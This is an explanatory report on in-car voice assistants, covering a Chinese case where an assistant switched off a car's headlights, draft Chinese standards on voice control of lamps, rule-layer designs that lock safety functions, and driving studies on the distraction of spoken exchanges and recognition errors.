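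Zeekr changed how its cloud software recognises vague commands, according to 黄, and began reviewing the functions that affect driving safety on all its models. The change in recognition should stop "turn off all lights" from reaching the headlights, but as Zeekr describes it, the protection still depends on the assistant detecting that a command is vague. It could fail if a driver says "make everything dark", or if the assistant mishears one clear request as another. Lynk & Co's remedy doesn't have this weakness, because if only a manual control can turn the headlights off in a moving car, a misunderstood command can't.

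### China's draft lighting standard

Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked for comments on five draft mandatory standards. One of them revises GB 4785, the standard for fitting exterior lamps to vehicles. This draft has new rules on voice and gestures, although most of the press coverage was about blue lamps that show when a driver-assistance system is on.

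Under these rules, drivers could not operate the listed lamps by gesture or switch them off by voice. They could still switch them on by voice, provided the car shows where the manual switch is. The listed lamps include the low and high beams, front fog lamps, turn signals, brake lamps and reversing lamps, according to *首次明确:L3级以下车辆禁止安装"小蓝灯"禁用语音手势控制车灯* (2026), a report on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网. The driver of the Z20 could still have made the original request, because the reading lamps are inside the car.

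The draft is stricter than Lynk & Co's update, which applies only while the car is moving. As 杭州网 describes it, the draft's ban on switching lamps off by voice makes no exception for a parked car. But the draft is looser than a full lock, because it allows carmakers to let drivers turn the lamps on by voice. That makes sense for headlights, since a driver who has lost them at night needs the quickest way to get them back. However, the draft does not require carmakers to offer this. A car whose assistant answered "temporarily unavailable" to such a request might still comply, as long as it had not turned the lights off by voice in the first place.

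Comments are open until 19 December 2026. *小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), on China's national radio site 央广网, gives a proposed starting date of 1 January 2028, with up to 48 months' transition for some technical clauses, such as those on headlight adjustment. But 杭州网 expects the standard to take effect in 2027. It links the voice rule to an earlier crash in which a car's lights went off after a voice error, and predicts that the standard will remove the danger completely.

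### Physical controls

Closing a function to voice leaves the driver to do the task by hand, so it makes sense only if there is a good manual control, and a touchscreen menu is not a good manual control.

A separate Chinese draft would deal with part of this problem. The ministry released it on 12 February 2026, thirteen days before the crash, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), so the crash can't have prompted it. The draft would require physical controls for 19 functions, 黄 reports, including gear selection, lights and warnings, wipers and demisting, and emergency operation of the windows. The stated reason is that drivers should be able to reach and use these controls without looking. A driver whose headlights had gone out would then have had a switch to feel for. But the switch would help only a driver who knew where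 it was, and someone who has always used voice may never have touched it. That may be why the lighting draft requires the car to point it out.

In October four Chinese government bodies, including the same ministry, proposed tighter testing of new car designs. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) reports the ministry's complaint that some manufacturers had rushed out models without enough validation. The draft includes specific testing requirements for virtual controls and new kinds of interaction between driver and car, and would apply to new models from 1 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026). Makers would have to supply extra material, which for new models includes 51 additional technical parameters, according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for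 Cars*. For models already on sale, they would have until 1 July 2027 to supply it.

Testing of this kind might have exposed the gap between Zeekr's stated rule and what its cars did. A tester could put a car on rollers, ask for less light in several hundred ways, and check whether the headlights ever went out, without needing to understand the language software.

### The case for a fixed rule

A lock keeps the headlights on even if the assistant misjudges the request. The other three policies all depend on the assistant's judgment when the driver makes a request. If it acts on the likeliest reading, it has to rank the readings correctly. If it asks when in doubt, it first has to notice the doubt, which the Z20's assistant apparently didn't. If it compares expected costs, it needs accurate probabilities.

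Even a rare error can affect many drivers when an assistant is used in many cars. If a million drivers each asked once a week after dark to turn off the lights, an assistant that wrongly turned off the headlights once in 10,000 requests would leave 100 drivers a week without them.

A lock also protects against requests that the driver never made, such as when a child in the back seat tells the car to turn everything off or the assistant mistakes a line from a radio play for a command. A software update can replace the assistant's language model overnight, and the new model may interpret an old phrase differently, but a lock built into another part of the car stays the same.

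CleanTechnica reaches the same conclusion from the *principle of least privilege* in computer security, under which a program should have only the access it needs for its job. An assistant that finds chargers and changes playlists doesn't need to control the headlights. CleanTechnica would let it handle such tasks freely, so that the worst result of an error is the wrong song or coffee shop. It suggests that regulators may need to define "No-Go Zones" for the rest. If critical functions do stay open to voice, it proposes that the driver should at least have a physical control that quickly overrides the assistant.

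A mandatory standard prevents carmakers from removing these locks later. Carmakers can install the locks themselves, as Lynk & Co did with an update released within about two days of the crash, but they can also undo them remotely, for instance because customers complain or a rival's assistant does more. Some experts also argue that Lynk & Co should have issued a formal recall, Caixin Global reports, because a recall gives owners more openness and assurance than a software update. Industry insiders quoted by Global Times are less concerned, saying that remote updates can often deal with faults that would have required a full recall in an older car.

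The same article quotes Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, who sees the crash as part of the development of smart cars rather than a failure of product quality. He expects voice recognition to take another five to ten years, or longer, to mature. Even if he is right, there is a good argument for locking some functions against voice control, because drivers will be using immature assistants in the meantime. Zhang also calls for clearer national standards and safety boundaries.

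### Harmless functions in harmful combinations

Designers who list functions to lock consider each one separately, so the list misses dangers that arise only when functions are combined. On a cold, wet night, a driver might ask the assistant to turn off the air conditioning, which also dries the air, and later to shut out outside air because of a smell. Either request is harmless by itself, but together they can mist up the windscreen so that the driver can't see the road even with the headlights on.

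Checking every combination of functions is a lot of work. If an assistant controls 40 functions, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A test team could quickly dismiss most of these as obviously harmless, but it would also have to consider the order of the requests, the weather and the car's speed.

Carmakers add to the problem when they let one phrase change several settings. Examples include "all lights", a "sleep mode" that dims the screens, reclines the seats and turns off the lamps, and a shortcut that a driver has made and forgotten. To stop these commands from turning off the headlights, the carmaker has to lock the headlights themselves, not just the phrase "headlights off". Even then, sleep mode could still recline the seat of someone who is driving.

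### The same action in different situations

How dangerous an action is also depends on where and when it happens. Turning off the headlights does little harm at noon on a clear day and is considerate at a drive-in cinema, but on an unlit highway at night it may kill someone. A rule that applies in every situation has to be strict enough for the highway, so it will sometimes block a sensible request.

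Refusing a voice command can itself create a risk. A driver who is dazzling an oncoming car should dip the headlights at once. On a literal reading of the Chinese draft, the driver couldn't do this by voice, because the high beam is one of the listed lamps and dipping it means switching it off. The draft would still let the driver switch the high beam on by voice, which is more dangerous when another car is approaching. With turn signals, switching on and switching off can both mislead other drivers. If the assistant mishears "left" as "right", the driver behind may pull out to overtake on the side the car is about to turn towards.

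Adding conditions helps, but each condition leaves gaps. Lynk & Co's rule applies when the car is in motion. If the software defines motion as a speed above zero, a driver could turn off the headlights by voice at a red light and then drive off without them. Xiaomi's requirement that the car be in Park closes this gap, since most drivers stay in Drive at a red light. But a driver parked on the edge of a dark road could still turn off the lamps that make the car visible to traffic behind.

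A restriction on voice control can also outlast the weakness that justified it. The current version of GB 4785 dates from 2019, so a rule written for the assistants of 2026 may still apply to much better ones in the 2030s. CleanTechnica favours no-go zones but says regulators should leave room for later changes, and it cites the ban on adaptive headlamps as an example of what to avoid.

### What drivers lose

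Voice control keeps the driver's hands on the wheel and can keep their eyes on the road. Closing a function to voice loses that benefit. The loss is almost nothing for turning off the headlights, because hardly anyone needs to do that while driving at night and a switch by the wheel is quick to use. It is larger for wipers in a sudden downpour, and larger still for a driver with limited use of one hand, who may have chosen the car for its voice control.

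When voice control of the sunroof failed on Hainan, the driver had to operate it by hand. Closing the sunroof to voice would make that necessary every time. The roof can trap fingers, which is an argument for doing so, but every driver caught in the rain would then have to find the switch. If every function that could conceivably hurt someone were closed to voice, the assistant could do little besides play music and give directions.

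The Z20's refusal to restore the lights may have been an ordinary fault. But if it came from a safety restriction on headlight commands, that restriction failed to prevent the dangerous change and then blocked the driver from reversing it. A safety restriction should block the change that creates the danger and allow the one that ends it. The difference is obvious for headlights at night but not for a window, because closing it may trap a child's hand and leaving it open may let the child lean out.

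### A separate layer of rules

CleanTechnica asks for something equivalent to an "air gap" between AI and the essential functions of a car, and Ismail wants anything critical to safe operation "siloed". Complete separation would also prevent the assistant from turning the headlights on. A less drastic design puts a *rule layer* between the two, meaning a separate, conventional program that checks each action the assistant proposes before the car carries it out. For "turn off all the lights", it could work as follows:

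1. The assistant proposes an operation in a fixed format, such as "all lamps: off".
2. The rule layer breaks this down into single actions, one for each lamp.
3. It reads the car's speed, the selected gear and the light outside from the car's own sensors.
4. It compares each action with its rules and refuses any that they forbid in the present conditions.
5. The car carries out the remaining actions, and the assistant tells the driver "Cabin lights off. The headlights stay on."

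The second step closes the gap that Zeekr's owners found, because the rules apply to the proposed action rather than the driver's words. "All lights", "everything off" and a forgotten shortcut all lead to the same proposal to turn off a headlight. The layer that applies the rules should sit as close to the lamps as possible, because a request from a phone app or the touchscreen may bypass it if it sits inside the assistant's own software.

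Because the layer knows the conditions, its rules can be finer than a list. The following examples are invented.

| Proposed action | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Headlights off | Moving, dark | Refuse |
| Headlights off | In Park, in a lit garage | Allow |
| Headlights on | Any | Allow |
| High beam on | Camera detects an oncoming car | Refuse |
| Air conditioning off | Outside air shut off, windscreen close to misting | Refuse, and say why |

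The second row would break the Chinese draft as 杭州网 describes it, so a carmaker selling there would have to refuse that request too.

The last row covers a combination. It specifies a condition the car must stay in, here a clear windscreen, and the layer refuses any action that would end it, whatever the driver asked for earlier. Another such rule is "While the car is moving in the dark, the headlights are on." Rules like these spare designers from listing thousands of combinations, but designers still have to think of each condition, and the car needs a sensor that can detect it. If the light sensor fails, the layer should assume it is dark, because leaving headlights on by day does far less harm than turning them off at night.

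A rule layer can also reduce the number of questions. If the assistant can check that the layer blocks turning off the headlights, it can rule out that reading of "turn off the lights" without asking "The headlights too?" It should still tell the driver which lights it left on, because a driver who had parked beside a dark road and wanted every light off would otherwise walk away and leave the battery draining.

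The layer can check only whether an action is safe, and an action the driver didn't want is often safe. It breaks no rule to set a route to Springfield, Illinois, when the driver meant Springfield, Missouri, or to send a message to the wrong Anna. For most requests, the assistant still has to decide whether to act or ask what the driver means.

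## What a spoken exchange costs a driver's attention

How often an assistant should ask depends partly on how much attention a question takes from the road. The examples of expected cost gave an exchange an invented value of 1, and driving experiments are the obvious place to look for a real one. Attention is hard to observe, because a driver trying to remember which Springfield the hotel is in looks much like a driver watching the traffic. Researchers therefore use effects they can record to infer a task's cognitive load, the demand it makes on the mind apart from the eyes and hands.

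### How researchers measure cognitive load

In the *detection response task*, a light near one eye comes on or a pad on the collarbone vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch worn on a finger or thumb. Under the international standard, a response counts only if made between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal. Drivers with busy minds press later and miss more signals. The test itself might distract drivers, so Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile*, put 19 people through the same simulated drives without it. Their ratings of how demanding the drives were did not differ significantly from those of the people who took the test.

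Lane keeping can be a misleading measure of attention. Drivers who look away from the road wander more within their lane, but drivers who are only thinking about something else tend to wander less than usual, so a driver who holds a steady line may still be preoccupied. Strayer and colleagues cite two reviews in which mental distraction slowed drivers' reactions but had no reliable effect on how well they controlled their position and speed.

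Eye trackers and cameras record where drivers look. For tasks on a screen, the US road safety agency NHTSA sets a limit of 2 seconds for a single glance away from the road and 12 seconds for all the glances a task needs. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) points out that NHTSA has no guidelines for voice systems. NHTSA's *Vehicle voice control interface performance evaluation final report* does suggest that glance measures and the vibrating version of the detection task could both be used to test them. Drivers who are thinking hard check the mirrors and the sides of the road less often, so they can keep their eyes ahead and still miss a car coming out of a side street.

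Researchers also ask drivers how hard a task was, usually with the NASA Task Load Index. Its six questions cover topics such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and drivers answer each on a 21-point scale.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, paid psychologists at the University of Utah to combine these measures into one rating from 1 to 5. Driving with no other task is 1. The top of the scale is a test in which the driver hears a sum, says whether it is right, hears a word to remember, and after two to five rounds recalls the words in order. The researchers put all the measures on a common scale, average them, and place every other task by its distance between the two ends:

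rating = 1 + 4 × (task − driving only) ÷ (memory test − driving only)

A rating of 3 means that a task added half as much load as the memory test. The rating doesn't measure how much more likely a crash becomes. The motoring association AAA nevertheless treats a rating of 2 or more as potentially dangerous (AAA, 2015). That includes talking to a passenger, which scored 2.33.

### The Utah experiments

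In 2013 Strayer and colleagues compared everyday activities in three settings: a laboratory with no driving, a simulator, and a car on residential streets. The laboratory group had 38 people and the simulator group 32, nearly all in their twenties. In one activity, people handled email and texts by voice. A hidden experimenter operated the system, so it made no speech-recognition errors.

Strayer, Turrill and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile II*, repeated the design with voice tasks, testing 45, 41 and 40 people in the three settings. For simple car commands, the driver heard a cue such as "You are getting hot" every 30 to 45 seconds and had to turn it into an instruction about the air conditioning. In another task, the driver used spoken menus to find a bank, a coffee shop or a restaurant. As before, a hidden experimenter made recognition perfect,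 except in a version of the menu task with deliberate errors. In the last task, the driver used the version of Apple's Siri available at the time for messages, social media and calendar entries.

| Activity while driving | Rating | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to the radio | 1.21 | 2013 |
| Listening to an audiobook | 1.75 | 2013 |
| Giving simple car commands | 1.88 | 2014 |
| Listening to messages | 2.18 | 2014 |
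| Talking on a hands-free phone | 2.27 | 2013 |
| Talking to a passenger | 2.33 | 2013 |
| Using spoken menus, no errors | 2.83 | 2014 |
| Listening to messages and composing replies | 3.08 | 2014 |
| Using spoken menus, with errors | 3.67 | 2014 |
| Using Siri | 4.15 | 2014 |

A short command that the car carried out at once was about as demanding as listening to an audiobook. Siri was much more demanding, although drivers neither touched nor looked at the phone. Strayer and colleagues attributed this to Siri's inconsistency. It responded differently to what seemed to be the same command, sometimes needed exact wording, and made drivers start a message again if it got a word wrong.

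A later Utah study tested three phone assistants with 65 drivers. The insurance trade magazine Carrier Management reports distraction ratings of 3.0 for Google Now, 3.4 for Siri and 3.8 for Microsoft's Cortana, with higher ratings for sending texts. The ratings depend on the chosen tasks as well as the software, so there is no fixed level of distraction for using a voice assistant.

*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested the voice systems built into ten 2015 cars. Each of 257 drivers, aged 21 to 70, drove one car around a 2.7-mile suburban loop at up to 25 miles an hour. At set points, an experimenter told the driver to call a contact, dial a number or, in most of the cars, tune the radio. Drivers then took the car home for five days to practise before a second test.

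The systems averaged 3.34, ranging from 2.37 for the Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 for the Mazda 6. Practice helped, but drivers who had practised still took 41.8 per cent longer to respond to the light while using the system than while only driving. The oldest group's reactions were 18.2 per cent slower than the youngest group's in plain driving and 29.7 per cent slower during voice tasks. A single estimate of how much attention an exchange takes would therefore be too low for many older drivers.

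### What lasted for 27 seconds

The best-known result of the ten-car study is that distraction can last up to 27 seconds after a driver has finished with a voice system. It came from the gaps between tasks, when drivers were still doing the detection task but had stopped talking to the car:

1. Strayer and colleagues sorted the responses from these gaps into three-second intervals, counted from the end of the last voice task.
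2. They averaged the reaction times in each interval over all ten cars.
3. They compared each average with reaction times from a lap with no voice tasks.
4. The difference stayed statistically significant until 27 seconds after the task.

Most of the effect faded well before then. The curve Strayer and colleagues fitted to the averages gives a reaction time of about 805 milliseconds in the first interval, 655 in the third and 533 in the ninth, so more than half the recovery came within nine seconds. On the five-point scale, load was level 5 after 3 seconds, level 3 after 9 and level 2 after 15.

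The 27 seconds is when the researchers could no longer detect a difference, and a larger experiment could detect a smaller difference. *The residual costs of multitasking*, by Turrill, Coleman and colleagues, found that reactions took about 18 seconds to return to normal after drivers used the three phone assistants. Those tasks may have been easier to stop thinking about, but the study also had only 65 drivers, which made a slight slowing harder to detect.

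According to Carrier Management, AAA's announcement attributed the 27 seconds to the worst systems and more than 15 seconds to the least distracting ones. The published analysis does not show this difference. The article's curve combines all the cars. The AAA Foundation's original report adds only separate curves for three age groups, and the effect lasted about equally long in all three. The combined curve also reached level 2 at 15 seconds, so the announcement's two figures may be two points on the same curve.

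More importantly, the 27-second after-effect followed a whole task, such as dialling a ten-digit number by voice. Tasks took longest in the Nissan Altima, averaging 37.6 seconds before practice and 28.5 after. A driver who asks for a route to Springfield will need time to refocus on the road whether or not the assistant asks which Springfield. Suppose the request and reply take 8 seconds and the after-effect lasts 27, for a total of 35. If the assistant also asks "Illinois or Missouri?" and that exchange takes 6 seconds, the total is 41. The question delays the recovery by 6 seconds but doesn't add a second one.

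That sum assumes that a longer conversation leaves the same after-effect as a short one, which the pooled curve can't confirm. It also assumes that the assistant asks its question straight after the driver's request. If it waits until the driver's attention is fully back on the road, the question may start a new after-effect.

### Hands-free talk and actual crashes

In experiments, talking consistently slows drivers' reactions. Monk and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues in which conversation, by phone or with a passenger, made drivers moderately slower to react to hazards and more likely to miss things at the edge of their vision. If these effects make driving less safe, drivers should crash more often while talking.

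*Naturalistic driving studies* look for such a difference. Researchers record ordinary driving with cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, then compare clips from just before a crash or near-crash with clips from other times. If drivers were on a hands-free call in 5 per cent of both sets of clips, the *odds ratio* is 1 and the call seems to have added no risk. Monk and colleagues list a series of these studies, published from 2006 to 2024, in which conversation was not associated with more crashes or near-crashes. Tasks that needed the driver's eyes and hands, such as using a hand-held phone, did raise the risk.

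Strayer (2015), in *Is the Technology in Your Car Driving You to Distraction?*, acknowledges that naturalistic studies often find odds ratios close to 1 for talking on a phone, and sometimes below 1. He counters with epidemiological studies that found a fourfold increase in the odds of a crash during phone use, and with a 2015 critique that questions whether the naturalistic method is valid. Neither group of studies measured brief exchanges with a car's assistant.

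Both the slower reactions and the unremarkable crash records could be real, because drivers adapt. They slow down, leave a bigger gap to the car in front, or stop talking during a difficult manoeuvre. People in ordinary traffic also choose when to make a call, whereas the Utah experimenters started each task at a set place on the route. A driver using an assistant has only some of that control, choosing when to make a request but not when the assistant asks about it, and may have reached a junction by then.

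Adapting doesn't fully make up for the distraction. In the 2014 simulator experiment, drivers with demanding voice tasks kept a longer distance from the car ahead, but Strayer and colleagues found that they still braked later after adjusting for that distance. On a dull road, though, conversation may keep a tired driver alert, which could offset some of the distraction's harm in crash totals.

Short exchanges are also hard to find in crash records because they fill so little of a drive. If a driver spends seven hours a week at the wheel and answers ten questions that last six seconds each, the exchanges take up one minute in 420. Even if the risk of a crash doubled during that minute, the driver's weekly risk would rise by only about a quarter of one per cent, far too little for a naturalistic study to detect. The total harm from a few short questions is therefore probably small, unless they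 tend to come at bad moments.

The link between load and crashes remains an assumption in the Utah work. Strayer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there was no comprehensive way to convert their ratings into crash risk, but thought it reasonable to assume that more load means more risk. The naturalistic results don't contradict this for very demanding tasks, but they make it hard to defend a danger threshold at a rating of 2, which would classify ordinary conversation as dangerous.

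### Speaking compared with using the controls

If an assistant declines a request, the driver has to use a screen or a switch, so the load of a question should also be compared with the load of doing the task by hand. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* summarises an on-road comparison of voice and manual control by Bruce Mehler, Bryan Reimer and colleagues at MIT's AgeLab, using two 2013 cars, a Chevrolet Equinox and a Volvo XC60. Drivers who placed calls or set destinations by hand looked away from the road more often and for longer than drivers who did so by voice. Drivers nevertheless rated the voice systems as more work. Voice saved time in the Chevrolet but not in the Volvo.

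The finding about glances matters most for safety, because looking away is the kind of distraction that naturalistic studies do link to crashes. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres during a two-second glance. Answering "Illinois or Missouri?" aloud is probably safer than picking a town from a list on the screen, even if it feels like more trouble.

Drivers still look away from the road when they use voice systems. In the ten-car study, they looked at the dashboard more, and at the mirrors and the road ahead less, than when they were only driving, even though the tasks took at most a button press to start. Showing the two Springfields on the screen while asking about them encourages drivers to look away in the same way.

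### A road test with Gemini

The Utah systems are more than a decade old, and newer in-car assistants understand speech far more flexibly. Monk and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Exponent and for Google, tested a pre-release version of Gemini Live, the conversational form of Google's assistant, in a Chevrolet Trailblazer. They recruited 32 drivers around Bowie, Maryland, and excluded six for reasons such as equipment failure. The route took a little over an hour and avoided highways.

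In some tasks, the driver asked Gemini one question and got one answer, which took about 30 seconds. In others, the conversation went at least two rounds and lasted about three minutes on average. The drivers mostly chose their own topics. For comparison, they also made hands-free calls, did the Utah memory test, and drove with no task except following directions on the screen.

| What the driver was doing | Vibrations missed |
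|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% |
| Talking on a hands-free call | 43.1% |
| Asking Gemini one question | 44.5% |
| Holding a longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% |
| Doing the memory test | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call. The longer conversations were significantly easier than the memory test, but single questions were not significantly easier. Drivers missed so many vibrations, even in the easiest condition, that reaction times alone were not a sound basis for comparison.

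Monk and colleagues followed the longer conversations for up to 14 turns or six minutes and found that drivers neither missed more vibrations nor responded more slowly as the conversations went on. But drivers chose when to stop, so those who found the conversation tiring may have dropped out before the later turns. Glances at the screen averaged well under two seconds in every condition. They were shorter in the long conversations than in the single questions, perhaps because the two taps that opened Gemini made up less of the task.

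These results confirm the older finding that talking to a car takes more attention than plain driving. But here an assistant took as much attention as a phone call, whereas in the Utah studies Siri scored almost two points higher than a hands-free call in 2014. Better recognition and freer wording would explain the difference, since Strayer and colleagues blamed Siri's errors and rigidity. But the tasks also changed, and chatting about a topic the driver chooses is easier than dictating a message or editing a calendar. A fair test would give a new assistant the old tasks.

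Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe use of assistants like Gemini in cars. They reason that talking to Gemini puts about as much mental load on drivers as a hands-free call, and that hands-free calls don't raise the risk of a crash. Their experiment supports the first claim. The second rests on the naturalistic studies, so anyone who shares Strayer's doubts about those studies will not accept the conclusion. Google also has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

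### What one more exchange adds

None of these studies compared how drivers handled the same request with and without a clarification question, so any estimate of how much attention one extra exchange takes has to combine results from experiments that varied other things.

*Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (Cooper, Ingebretsen and Strayer, 2014) provides the closest evidence on how the number of turns affects a driver's attention. Thirty-six drivers aged 22 to 36 each drove six cars around a residential loop while placing calls and choosing music by voice. The systems required different numbers of steps for the same task. This table shows how many turns and words each system needed to dial a number, along with its mental workload rating across all tasks.

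| System | Spoken turns | Words spoken by the system | Load rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 4 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Hyundai | 7 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Chrysler | 4 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Ford | 6 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Mercedes | 6 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Chevrolet | 6 | 25 | 3.7 |

The Hyundai system took the most turns but put the second-lowest mental workload on drivers. Across the cars, workload was closely correlated with how long the tasks took (0.96) and how often the system misunderstood (0.85), but not significantly with the number of turns (0.44) or words (0.14). Drivers needed 20 seconds on average to place a call with the Toyota system and 29 with the Chevrolet. The AAA Foundation's summary, *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (2014), concludes that systems with more steps and fewer errors do better than shorter, less accurate ones.

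This is encouraging for people who want the assistant to ask, because a clarification question adds a step to prevent an error. But with only six cars, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with no relationship or a strong one, so it can't show that turns don't matter. The extra turns in these systems were also mostly routine prompts, which drivers had practised until they made no mistakes. A question about which Springfield the driver means is unexpected and takes some thought.

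Cooper and colleagues averaged load over the whole drive, including the gaps between tasks, so a longer task raises the average by filling more of the drive, even if it is no harder at any moment. This could explain the correlation between load and task time. The Gemini results fit this explanation, since load stayed level as conversations went on. If both are right, the total attention an exchange demands grows roughly in proportion to its length, and a designer can reduce it by making questions shorter.

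The Gemini figures allow a rough estimate of how much one question distracts a driver. If a question and its answer take six seconds, the pad vibrates about one and a half times during the exchange. The miss rate was about 14 percentage points higher for drivers in conversation than for drivers who were only following directions, so one exchange would cause about 0.2 extra misses, or one for every five exchanges. This estimate assumes that a clarification question is no harder than ordinary chat, and it counts missed vibrations rather than missed hazards such as cyclists. Still, it describes the effect of a question more realistically than 27 seconds of impairment does.

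How much attention a question takes also depends on its content. In the 2014 ratings, spoken menus scored almost a point higher than simple commands, even with perfect recognition. Some of the difference may come from having to hear, remember and choose between options. But the menu tasks also involved listening to restaurant reviews and making reservations, and drivers giving simple commands had long stretches of plain driving in between. Strayer and colleagues advise keeping menus to four or five items because working memory is limited. "Illinois or Missouri?" is well within that limit, but a list of five chargers with their distances and prices exceeds it, because each item contains three facts.

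Composing a reply adds to the effort of listening. Drivers who only listened to messages scored 2.18, and those who also composed replies scored 3.08. Monk and colleagues cite other experiments in which speaking interfered with driving more than listening did. A confirmation should therefore be easier to answer than an open question, since the driver doesn't have to compose a "yes", and a choice between two named towns should fall in between. This ranking is an inference from experiments with much longer messages, none of which compared the three forms of question.

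There is even less evidence about waiting. Some of the six cars made drivers wait until the system had finished speaking, or repeated each command back before going on. This lengthened the tasks, but the researchers did not measure load during the pauses separately. A pause might let the driver look around. It might also be a strain if the driver has to remember the request until the assistant responds, or remember three options while merging and answer afterwards. The memory test at the top of the Utah scale is hard for much the same reason, since people have to remember words while doing something else.

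## What a wrong guess costs and whether a driver can correct it

A wrong guess has costs of its own, and the case for acting first assumes that drivers will notice the mistake and can easily undo it. An analysis of Ford's Sync voice system, described in UXPA's *Listen Up*, listed the possible errors at each step of a task and rated the likelihood and severity of each. Severity is easier to judge when it is split into five parts:

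- the *direct effect*, meaning what the wrong action does;
- *surprise*, while the driver works out why the car has done something unexpected;
- the *time until the driver notices*, because some effects grow;
- the *effort of correction*, in words, glances and button presses;
- *lost trust*, which can put the driver off using the assistant on later trips.

| | Wrong Queen song | Wrong Springfield | Message to the wrong Anna |
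|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Some unwanted music | A detour that grows by the minute | The wrong person reads something private |
| Surprise | Slight | Slight, until a road sign reveals the mistake | None, until a puzzled reply arrives |
| Time until noticed | Seconds | Seconds, or more than an hour | Possibly days |
| Effort of correction | One word | Two words, and the drive back | An apology |
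| Lost trust | Little | Enough to make some drivers type the next destination | Enough to make some drivers give up dictating messages |

If the assistant picks the wrong Springfield, most of the possible loss depends on when the driver notices. The two towns lie in nearly opposite directions from St. Louis, so each minute on the wrong road wastes about two minutes. The average loss could be the 10 units assumed earlier if nine drivers in ten noticed at once and lost 2 units each, while the tenth lost 82. If an announcement halved the number who failed to notice, the average would fall to 6. The assistant could then act when it was 83 per cent sure instead of 90, even though its guesses were no more accurate. REVOIR similarly counts easy correction as a reason to act.

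Noticing sooner does much less good with the message. Once Anna has read it, the driver can explain but can't take it back.

### Driving while the assistant makes mistakes

Kun, Paek and Medenica (2007) found in a simulator study, *The Effect of Speech Interface Accuracy on Driving Performance*, that frequent mistakes by the system can affect how people steer. Twenty people each gave 72 voice commands to change channels on a police radio while following another car at 60 miles an hour along a winding two-lane road. The system responded correctly to a fixed share of commands regardless of what the drivers said, 89 per cent in some runs and 44 per cent in others. In half the runs, drivers had to press a button on the centre console before speaking.

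Steering wheel angle varied significantly more at the lower accuracy, which Kun and colleagues interpret as extra effort to stay in the lane. Drivers held their lane position about as well as they did at the higher accuracy, except that they wandered more when they also had to press the button. The researchers suspect that frustrated drivers were jabbing at it. Drivers who were asked whether the system frustrated them most often answered "somewhat" at the lower accuracy and "not quite" at the higher.

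The experiment also compared two kinds of failure. For ten participants, the system misunderstood the command, and they had to say "Cancel" and start again. For the other ten, it failed to understand the command at all, and they only had to repeat it. This is roughly the difference between an assistant that guesses wrongly and one that asks the driver to repeat the command. The kind of failure had no significant effect on driving, but with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The wrong guesses were also unusually easy to correct, because the system read back each channel and always recognised "Cancel".

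Kun and colleagues call 44 per cent accuracy unrealistically poor, but they measured steering only while people were talking to the system, which leaves out the extra time that errors take. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a command needs an average of 1.1 attempts at 89 per cent accuracy and 2.3 at 44 per cent.

Two similar experiments found less effect on driving. In *Speech Recognition and In-Vehicle Telematics Devices* (McCallum, Campbell and Richman, 2004), accuracy made no significant difference to the average speed or lane keeping of 24 drivers. In *Voice-Controlled In-Vehicle Systems* (Sokol, Chen and Donmez), 20 drivers used two simulated systems on a city road. One was right 90 per cent of the time in all conditions. The other was equally accurate in quiet, but dropped to 70 per cent when music was playing and to 30 per cent during a recording of children arguing.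 Speed and lane keeping were no different with the two systems.

With the children arguing, the drivers rated the weaker system about one point lower for satisfaction on a five-point scale, even though the noise was an obvious excuse for its mistakes. Drivers therefore seem unlikely to forgive an assistant's mistakes even when conditions are difficult.

These results don't show that errors are safe. Sokol and colleagues left out the moments when the car in front braked, which is when a preoccupied driver is most likely to be in trouble. They report that McCallum's drivers tended to respond better to emergency braking when recognition was more accurate, but the trend was not statistically significant.

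### How drivers respond to mistakes on real roads

In simulators, participants followed instructions about what to do after an error. Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2016) observed what people do in their own cars for the NHTSA report *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation*. Their team rode with 64 regular users of voice control on half-hour drives in Maryland and Washington state. Each driver demonstrated up to six tasks they already did by voice, on systems made before 2014.

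After the system made a mistake, many drivers repeated the command more loudly or slowly, or turned towards where they thought the microphone was. Some deliberately mispronounced names that the system usually got wrong. One said they ended up pulling over and doing the task by hand. Others kept the wrong radio station or temperature, and some even accepted a phone call to the wrong person. One driver was pleased that the system "at least did a task related to what I asked".

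Drivers may have been more accepting than usual because they were only demonstrating the tasks and didn't need the results.

The drivers also judged the system leniently, often blaming themselves for errors and saying it normally worked better. Jenness and colleagues recruited only people who used voice control regularly, which would have excluded anyone put off by early mistakes. That may explain the apparent conflict with the lower ratings in Sokol's experiment.

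Cancelling was often harder than it should have been. Some systems took no commands while they were speaking, so the driver had to wait for a prompt to finish before cancelling. Others misheard "Cancel" as a different command, which left the driver with two mistakes to undo. Drivers often resorted to pressing a button to restart the system.

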